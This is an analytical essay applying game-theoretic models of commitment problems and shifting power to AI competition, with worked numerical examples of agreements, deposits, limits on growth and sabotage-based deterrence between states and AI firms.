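Powell argues that the problem posed by a prize that nobody can divide is also one of commitment. If A had a 60% chance of winning a war, both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds. A could then expect 30 instead of 24, and B 20 instead of 16. But whoever lost the draw could still go to war, which would be worth more to it than accepting nothing.

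### Slow growth can have the same effect

Powell's condition compares one year with the next, so it seems to require a sudden change. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, finds a broader condition under which slow but persistent shifts can also cause war. A longer example shows how. At a discount factor of 0.95, 10 a year is worth 200.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 and after |
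|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A can secure | 120 | 105 | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| B can secure | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 100 |

No agreement here satisfies both parties at every date. Comparing neighbouring years would not reveal this, because the surplus is 40 on every date and B's discounted rise is never more than about 12 in a year. From year 4, B can secure 100, which is worth about 81 in year 0. Even if A received everything until year 4, it could expect only about 119, and it can secure 120 by acting at once.

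Krainin also finds that a shift may cause war only after a delay. If B's growth began a year later, A would do better to cooperate for one more year and then act. A few quiet years are therefore weak evidence that an agreement can survive the growth still to come.

### Could the growing party limit its own growth?

Conflict would hurt B too, so B has a reason to prevent it. Fearon noted in passing that a rising state might give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. Thomas Chadefaux develops this into an objection in *Bargaining over power* (2011). In his basic model, if states can negotiate over the sources of their power, a shift in power doesn't lead to war, however large it would otherwise have been.

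In the example, B could accept a limit this year that lets it secure only 25 next year instead of 45. It could then promise A this year's 10 and 25 next year, worth 30 today. B would get 20, twice what it would get if A acted. A wouldn't need to trust B to restrain itself later, because B would give up the means of taking more before the danger arises.

States have shown this kind of restraint. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at about two thirds the size of Britain's so that Britain wouldn't attack. The United States had one of the fastest-growing navies after the First World War, but under the Washington treaty it destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than it looks, because a state that expects trouble may never start building. It may also explain why few wars begin with a pre-emptive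 strike.

The limit has to cover the things that make a party strong, and a party can't hand over experience or unlearn an idea. Chadefaux replies that skill matters mostly in combination with material resources, which a party can give up. In one version of his argument, power depends on resources $M$ and know-how $I$ through

$$M^{a}I^{1-a},\qquad 0<a<1 .$$

If $a$ is one half and B's know-how triples, B can keep its power constant by cutting its resources to a third. For an AI developer, that would mean giving up two thirds of its chips each time its algorithms became three times as good.

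Such cuts also destroy benefits, because the same chips serve customers. A and B can secure 40 between them through conflict, so the agreement must leave them at least that much to share. This year brings in 10, so each later year must bring in at least 7.5. If limiting B's growth reduces benefits by more than 2.5 a year, too little is left to satisfy both. Chadefaux notes that China might not be willing to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours.

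He identifies other obstacles. A growing party that cares little about the future won't sacrifice much today to avoid a later conflict. A party that weakens itself to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against all the others, so B might rather fight A than weaken itself if it has more to lose to C. Leaders may also face a backlash at home. Many on the Japanese right saw the London Naval Treaty of 1930 as treason, and after Japan signed it, somebody tried to assassinate the prime minister. And the current government can't offer much reassurance if a less restrained one might replace it.

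### When the growth might be secret

Rivals also have to be able to see whether a growing party is keeping to a limit. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study states that choose whether to invest in military power. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. But a state that can hide its investment may try to present its rival with a finished weapon, and the rival may strike without conclusive evidence.

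In the earlier example, even a little suspicion can be enough for this. Suppose B grows only if it starts a secret programme, and that otherwise A gets 7 a year and B gets 3. Honest cooperation is worth 35 to A and 15 to B. If B builds in secret and succeeds, it gets $3+36=39$. If A finds out in time and acts, B gets 10. B will therefore try unless A's chance of finding out in time is at least about 83%.

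A can secure 30 by acting, but expects at most $7+0.8\times 5=11$ if it waits while B is building. A prefers to act once it puts the chance of a secret programme above about 21%, so it might attack B even when B has kept its word. Inspections can prevent this if they reassure A, but they do nothing about growth that everyone already expects.

### How quickly could AI shift power?

Some evidence suggests that people act on these incentives. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell says the strongest statistical evidence comes from American state politics. Parties that expect to lose control of a legislature are more likely to pass rules that make their policies hard to undo, even though the rules have drawbacks. But elections can shift power much faster than ordinary economic growth can, and Powell has suggested that differences in growth between countries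 are too small to cause war in this way. He also notes that a party falling behind can often offset part of the shift by spending more on its own power. He considers it an open question how much conflict the mechanism explains.

Applying it to AI requires inference, since Powell, Fearon and Chadefaux weren't modelling AI. Suppose a country's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of the total amount of some resource that it and its rival hold, and that its share starts at 30%. If the resource is economic output and the country's economy grows 6 percentage points faster than its rival's, its share rises to about 31% in a year. If the resource is computing power, and the country's supply quadruples while its rival's doubles, its share rises to 46%.

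In Powell's model of war between very patient states, the first of these shifts leads to conflict only if fighting destroys less than about 1% of what is at stake. The second leads to conflict if fighting destroys less than about 14%. Computing power is a poor measure of military strength, so these figures only illustrate why Powell's doubt about economic growth might not extend to AI.

A faster shift also reduces how much the growing party can hand over before it becomes strong. In the example, B could hand over a full year's benefits, worth 10, before it was able to take 45. If the same change took a month, B could hand over less than 1 in that time, and the most it could promise A would fall from 14 to about 6. A shift as fast as the 18-month race in Gan's model of competing labs would leave little time for a schedule of transfers to work.

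However, what a party can secure depends on more than its capability. A country with the best AI still has to turn it into products or weapons, and its rival may be able to guarantee itself a tolerable outcome with nuclear weapons. If A were sure of keeping 25 next year, B could secure no more than 25, and A would have no reason to act now. So we can't tell whether a preventive conflict is likely just by estimating how far ahead one country's models are.

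The danger from AI can also reduce the temptation, depending on when it applies. If any breakdown carried a 50% chance of a disaster that left both sides with nothing, A could expect only 15 from a breakdown now, and B only 22.5 from one next year. B could then promise A 32, and A would wait. But if safety research were going to remove the danger by next year, B would again be able to take 45 then, while A could still expect 15 from a breakdown now. Despite the 50% chance of disaster, A would narrowly prefer a breakdown now to the 14 it could expect by waiting.

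*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that secrecy and especially commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A country that feared falling behind might also take action short of war. Levy points out that even a limited shift in power can provoke a limited strike, and sabotaging a rival's data centres or cutting off its chip supply could serve the same purpose.

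Companies can also act before they lose their lead, though not by going to war. If Alder leads the market today and expects Birch to overtake it next year, Alder might drop the shared safety check now and sign customers to long contracts while its system is still the best. Birch could offer Alder a share of its future revenue to prevent this, but Alder would have to believe that Birch would still pay once it was ahead.

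## What can be done when no lasting agreement is possible?

If Alder doesn't believe that Birch will share its revenue after pulling ahead, the two firms can still try something short of a permanent agreement. When no terms satisfy every party's participation constraint at every date, the parties can make an agreement that covers fewer dates, let a party leave temporarily, make leaving less valuable, or give the party that is falling behind a better reason to wait.

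### Agreeing for a shorter time

Suppose that B alone could earn 2 in year 0, 4 in year 1 and 8 a year after that. Together, A and B would earn 10 a year. Apart, they would earn 5 in year 0, 7 in year 1 and 11 a year after that. No lasting agreement can satisfy both, because from year 2 they would earn more apart. But a two-year agreement would gain them $5+0.8\times 3=7.4$. It works because it has to satisfy both parties on fewer dates, not because it makes leaving less attractive. Its drawback is that its limits end just as B's systems become most capable.

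Inspections and limits protect nobody after they end, so a short agreement should start with safety work that nobody can undo, such as published research. This can backfire if fear of a disaster holds the parties together. Suppose separating brings a 5% yearly chance of a disaster that ends both parties' benefits. What A and B could get from year 2 onward by separating then falls from 55 to $11/(1-0.8\times 0.95)=45.8$, and a lasting agreement worth 50 becomes possible. If their research cut the risk to 2%, they would get 50.9 by separating and would do so, and everyone else would face a 2% yearly risk instead of none. This objection doesn't apply if the agreement is going to end anyway.

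An agreement with a known end date can also fail long before that date. If Alder and Birch hold back only because of the prospect of later cooperation, they will race in the final year. Since both can foresee this, they will also race in the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so a thirty-year agreement would fail just as a three-year one would.

Alder and Birch can avoid this if neither knows which year will be the last. In the earlier example of two equally strong firms, a violation brings 7 instead of 5, a gain of 2 today. If the punishment is a year in which only the victim races, the violator gets 1 instead of 5 a year later, provided the agreement is still running. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a probability $p$ that the agreement continues for another year, both hold back if

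$$0.8\,p\times 4\ \ge\ 2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\ \ge\ 0.625 .$$

At exactly that probability, the agreement lasts 2.7 years on average, which is shorter than the planned length of the three-year agreement that would fail on its first day. The parties could get a similar effect by ending the agreement after a particular event instead of on a set date, but only if neither can predict when the event will happen.

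The parties could also remove the gain from cheating in the final year. Gan's monitored pause doesn't depend on later rounds of cooperation, because inspectors can catch a breakout early enough for the other country to respond. A deposit that the firms get back a year after the agreement ends, if they complied, would also work. For Alder and Birch, it would have to be more than 2.5, because a gain of 2 from racing in the last year is worth as much to them as 2.5 a year later.

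In practice, people don't reason all the way back from a known end date. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel find that experienced players cooperate until shortly before the last round, and that the breakdown moves earlier only slowly as they gain experience. The parties could therefore plausibly cooperate for a few years under an agreement with a fixed end date, but they shouldn't count on cooperation in its last months, when the systems would be most dangerous.

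### Letting a party leave and sign again

Keeping every party in an agreement at all times is not always worthwhile. *A Dynamic Principal Agent Problem with One-sided Commitment* (Zhang and Zhu, 2022) models an employer who hires one worker at a time. If the worker quits, both bear a cost and the employer hires someone else. In this model, a contract good enough to stop the worker from ever quitting is usually too expensive. The employer does better by ensuring only that the worker wants to sign, and preparing for the worker to leave. Sometimes the employer designs the contract so that the worker quits once a cheaper replacement is available.

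Something similar can happen with A and B if B's advantage is temporary. Suppose B could earn 8 a year alone in years 2 and 3 but only 3 a year afterwards, because A catches up. Counted from year 2, leaving is worth $8+0.8\times 8+0.64\times 15=24$ to B. If A keeps B in throughout, A has at most 26 left. If A lets B go and signs a new agreement in year 4 that gives B 3 a year, A gets

$$3+0.8\times 3+0.64\times 35=27.8 .$$

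A gains from letting B leave because it no longer has to make the agreement worthwhile for B in the two years when it would have to give up the most to do so. But nothing limits B's systems in those years. If each of those years carries a 5% chance of disaster, A gets 25.5 by letting B leave and 27.3 by keeping B in the agreement, so A should keep B in.

The comparison with employment has one important weakness. Zhang and Zhu's employer signs the next contract with a different worker, and their model doesn't follow the one who left. A can't replace B. B would spend two years developing without limits and might come back stronger or not at all. It would be safer to let B suspend only the adjustable terms, such as revenue sharing and joint projects, while the core requirements and inspections stay in force.

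### Deposits and hostages

A party can also give itself a reason to stay in an agreement by handing over something it would lose by leaving. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson compares this to exchanging hostages. He points out that the best hostage is one that its owner values and the holder doesn't, because the holder then has no reason to keep it.

*Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposes a deposit for cases such as climate treaties, where nobody can collect fines. Every party decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If all pay, each gets its deposit back once it has contributed its agreed share. If anyone refuses, the institution returns all the deposits and there is no agreement, so nobody risks being the only one bound.

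An earlier version, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), works out how large the deposit must be. Let $\bar c_i$ be party $i$'s agreed contribution, $a_i$ what each unit costs it and $b_i$ what it gains from each unit that anybody contributes. By contributing nothing, it saves $a_i\bar c_i$ but loses $b_i\bar c_i$, so it contributes if the deposit satisfies

$$d_i\ >\ (a_i-b_i)\,\bar c_i .$$

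Suppose three countries each promise 10 units of safety research, and each unit costs 1 and is worth 0.5 to every country. Each country gains 5 if all three contribute, but any one of them could gain another 5 by contributing nothing, so each deposit must exceed 5 to deter this. A country therefore needs more than 15 at the start to cover both the research and the deposit. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing a large project into yearly steps, so that poorer parties can reuse the same deposit each year.

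These deposits deter a party from failing to do its share. Keeping B in the equal split requires a deposit that B loses if it leaves. Leaving is worth 3 more to B than staying in year 1, and 5 more from year 2 on. B could therefore deposit 3 in year 0 and another 2 in year 1, and receive a yearly income from the deposit for as long as it stays. At a discount factor of 0.8, a yearly income of 0.2 per unit deposited is just enough to make depositing worthwhile.

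| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's equal share | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B pays into the deposit | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B's income from the deposit | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| B ends up with | 2.6 | 4 | 6 |

B gets exactly what it got under the repaired schedule, but B now pays for its own later benefits. A therefore receives 5 every year, and B doesn't have to trust A to pay more later.

The income from the deposit matters more than its size. If a deposit of 5 units earned only 0.25 a year, B would lose income worth only 1.25 by forfeiting it, because under this arrangement B never expected to get the 5 units back. Promising to return the deposit on a fixed date doesn't solve the problem, since B can wait until it gets the money back and then leave.

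Parties also tend to lack the means to make a deposit when they most need one. In the earlier example of a rapid shift in power, A acts now because B will be able to take 45 next year. To persuade A to wait, B would have to accept 25 next year, so it would need a deposit worth 20 by then. This year's benefits are only 10, and A needs all of them, so a party in B's position could make such a promise only if it already owned something valuable.

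Somebody also has to be trusted to hold the deposit. In *Why Explicit Performance Bonds Are Absent from Employment Contracts*, Arvan and Esfahani (1993) argue that employers rarely take deposits from workers as security against shirking because an employer could hire more and more people, collect their deposits and then cheat all of them. The more it collects, the more it gains by cheating, while the profit from staying honest is limited. The same problem would arise if A held B's deposit. Cooperation is worth 10 more to A than going it alone, so A would rather seize a deposit of more than 10 than keep paying B the income on it.

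A neutral holder of the deposits has less reason to cheat. Gerber and Wichardt suggest the World Bank, which would only have to keep a forfeited deposit. That is easier than collecting a fine, but the holder still has to decide whether a party has complied. If it catches only half of all violations, the deposit must be twice as large to be as strong a deterrent. *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy, 2013) examines how imperfect monitoring and incomplete membership affect such a system.

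AI makes the deposit holder's job harder. A sum that is large today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed, and that country might take the deposit back by force. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers deposits that the United States might make to reassure its rivals. It suggests housing American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control, while the United States continues to use them remotely. The chips could stay there indefinitely and remain useful, so the deposit would not need a return date. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise, so to attack a rival, the United States would have to attack the host at the same time.

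### Limiting the growth itself

The parties can also limit the inputs that make an outside option grow, such as chips, chip factories and large training runs. Slowing a shift in power can be enough to make an agreement possible, even if the limit doesn't prevent the shift. Suppose B's ability to take 45 developed in equal steps over four years instead of arriving after one. A could then receive almost all of the benefits in the meantime, worth about 31 in total. A would wait, because it could secure only 30 by acting now. If the shift took three years, waiting would be worth only about 27.

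Under joint limits, both parties give up products they could have built with more computing power, perhaps for decades under a halt like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Because algorithms keep improving, the parties also have to restrict research. If they can't verify those restrictions, the growing party can keep improving how well it would do outside the agreement while still obeying the limit on chips.

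MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could still hold back countries that don't join. This would work best while those countries depend on the coalition's supply, because a country that can make its own chips is harder to stop. The limits are therefore easier to establish before the growing party has its own factories, and it has to agree to them while it can still expect to gain from the coalition.

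### Threatening a party that leaves

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another with threats rather than deposits, an approach they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to achieve dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and escalating to physical attacks only if that failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect each state to hold back because it knows its rivals would do this, much as nuclear powers avoid attacking one another. They think that a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would prohibit, and that states would break a treaty not backed by the threat of force.

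A threat of sabotage lowers the value of leaving only by as much as the sabotage would set the leaver back. Suppose it would cut B's earnings outside the agreement from 6 to 2 a year until B recovered. If recovery took one year, leaving would be worth 26 in total, still more than the 25 from an equal split. If recovery took two years, leaving would be worth 22.8, but B would stay only if it thought the others were at least 70% likely to carry out the threat.

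According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), sabotage would probably only delay a rival's AI project. Developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged model, and their computing power may be spread over many sites. In the war games that informed this judgement, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept developing AI. If delay isn't enough to deter a state that expects to dominate the world, its rivals would have to threaten its other assets too, which would make a wider war more likely.

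The parties may also disagree about when an attack is justified. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the red line, but companies are likely to approach it gradually, and a rival may not notice that they have crossed it until it is too late. MIRI would set the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could check this more easily, but states would have to give up more of AI's benefits.

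*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, would not deter a state from building artificial general intelligence. In the paper's model, the first state to acquire it dominates its rivals so completely that they cannot retaliate. This objection applies less to MAIM because rivals would act before the project succeeded, but they would have to recognise the danger in time.

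Nuclear weapons could also make an early attack too frightening. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless computing. But they don't rule it out, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to sceptics that national security officials will understand the stakes, and that even allies would fear losing control of such a system.

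In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. The figures are his own judgements, but they show how a threat can be unreliable even when each step it depends on is fairly likely.

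*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better hardware and algorithms will make deterrence temporary, though it notes that a race risks escalation too. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend deterrence to last for decades either. They want states to use the time it gives them to agree on inspections and joint off-switches, and to build data centres far from cities in case an attack happens anyway.

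A larger group of countries could put most of the world's computing power in a few supervised sites and let a minority of members switch it off. Suppose each of ten members independently has a 50% chance of being willing to act against a real violation. If any three can switch off the violator's computers, there is a 95% chance that they will. If it takes six, the chance is 38%. But if each member also has a 10% chance of wanting to act when there has been no violation, the three-member rule produces a false shutdown 7% of the time, while the six-member rule almost never does. A low threshold makes the threat more believable to a strong member but also makes membership riskier for everyone.

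### Reassuring the party that is falling behind

When A acts early because it fears what B will do later, B can try to make waiting more attractive to A. Patell and Guest study how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. Convincing them would give the party that is falling behind more reason to stay in an agreement, without requiring the other party to stop becoming more capable.

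In the rapid-shift example, A can secure 30 now and expects 14 from waiting if B later takes all it can. Suppose a restrained B would leave A 30 next year instead of 5, which would make waiting worth 34. If A is certain that B will become strong, it waits only if it is at least 80% confident that B will be restrained. If A thinks B has only a 50% chance of becoming strong, and expects 34 if B does not, 60% confidence is enough. If B's chance of becoming strong is 20% or less, A waits without any reassurance. Patell and Guest therefore consider restraint more promising when rivals doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage.

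Spending money to show good intentions doesn't help much. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it would spend the same amount and break its promise later. Public promises work only if breaking them would still harm the state once it was dominant, and by then it may no longer care what others think or may have a new government with different aims.

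Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that its AI systems follow, and give Congress more control over the first use of force. A stronger approach would be to build systems that are unable to help attack other countries, or that reliably refuse to. Rivals would have to verify this, rule out secret systems and trust that today's AI wouldn't help build a less restrained successor, and nobody can yet give them that assurance. But the measures may not have to work forever, because a rival could catch up or negotiate a more lasting settlement in the meantime.

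### Preparing for failure

People outside the agreement have no say in its terms, but they would share the consequences if it broke down. Governments that don't control frontier AI can still prepare for somebody to use it dangerously. They can fix vulnerable software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile medical supplies and make sure hospitals and power grids can recover from an attack. Governments that depend on one country's AI services also need an alternative in case that country leaves the agreement and cuts them off.

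Other governments should also prepare for a crisis between the leading powers. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could leave leaders less time to decide and tempt them to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. Other governments could press the nuclear powers to keep people in charge of those decisions and maintain direct lines of communication.

Preparing for an agreement's collapse could make the agreement slightly less stable by reducing the parties' fear of a disaster, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose that without preparation the agreement has a 30% chance of collapsing and a collapse has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, so the overall risk of disaster is 6%. If better defences raised the chance of collapse to 40% but cut the chance that a collapse causes a disaster to 10%, the overall risk would fall to 4%.
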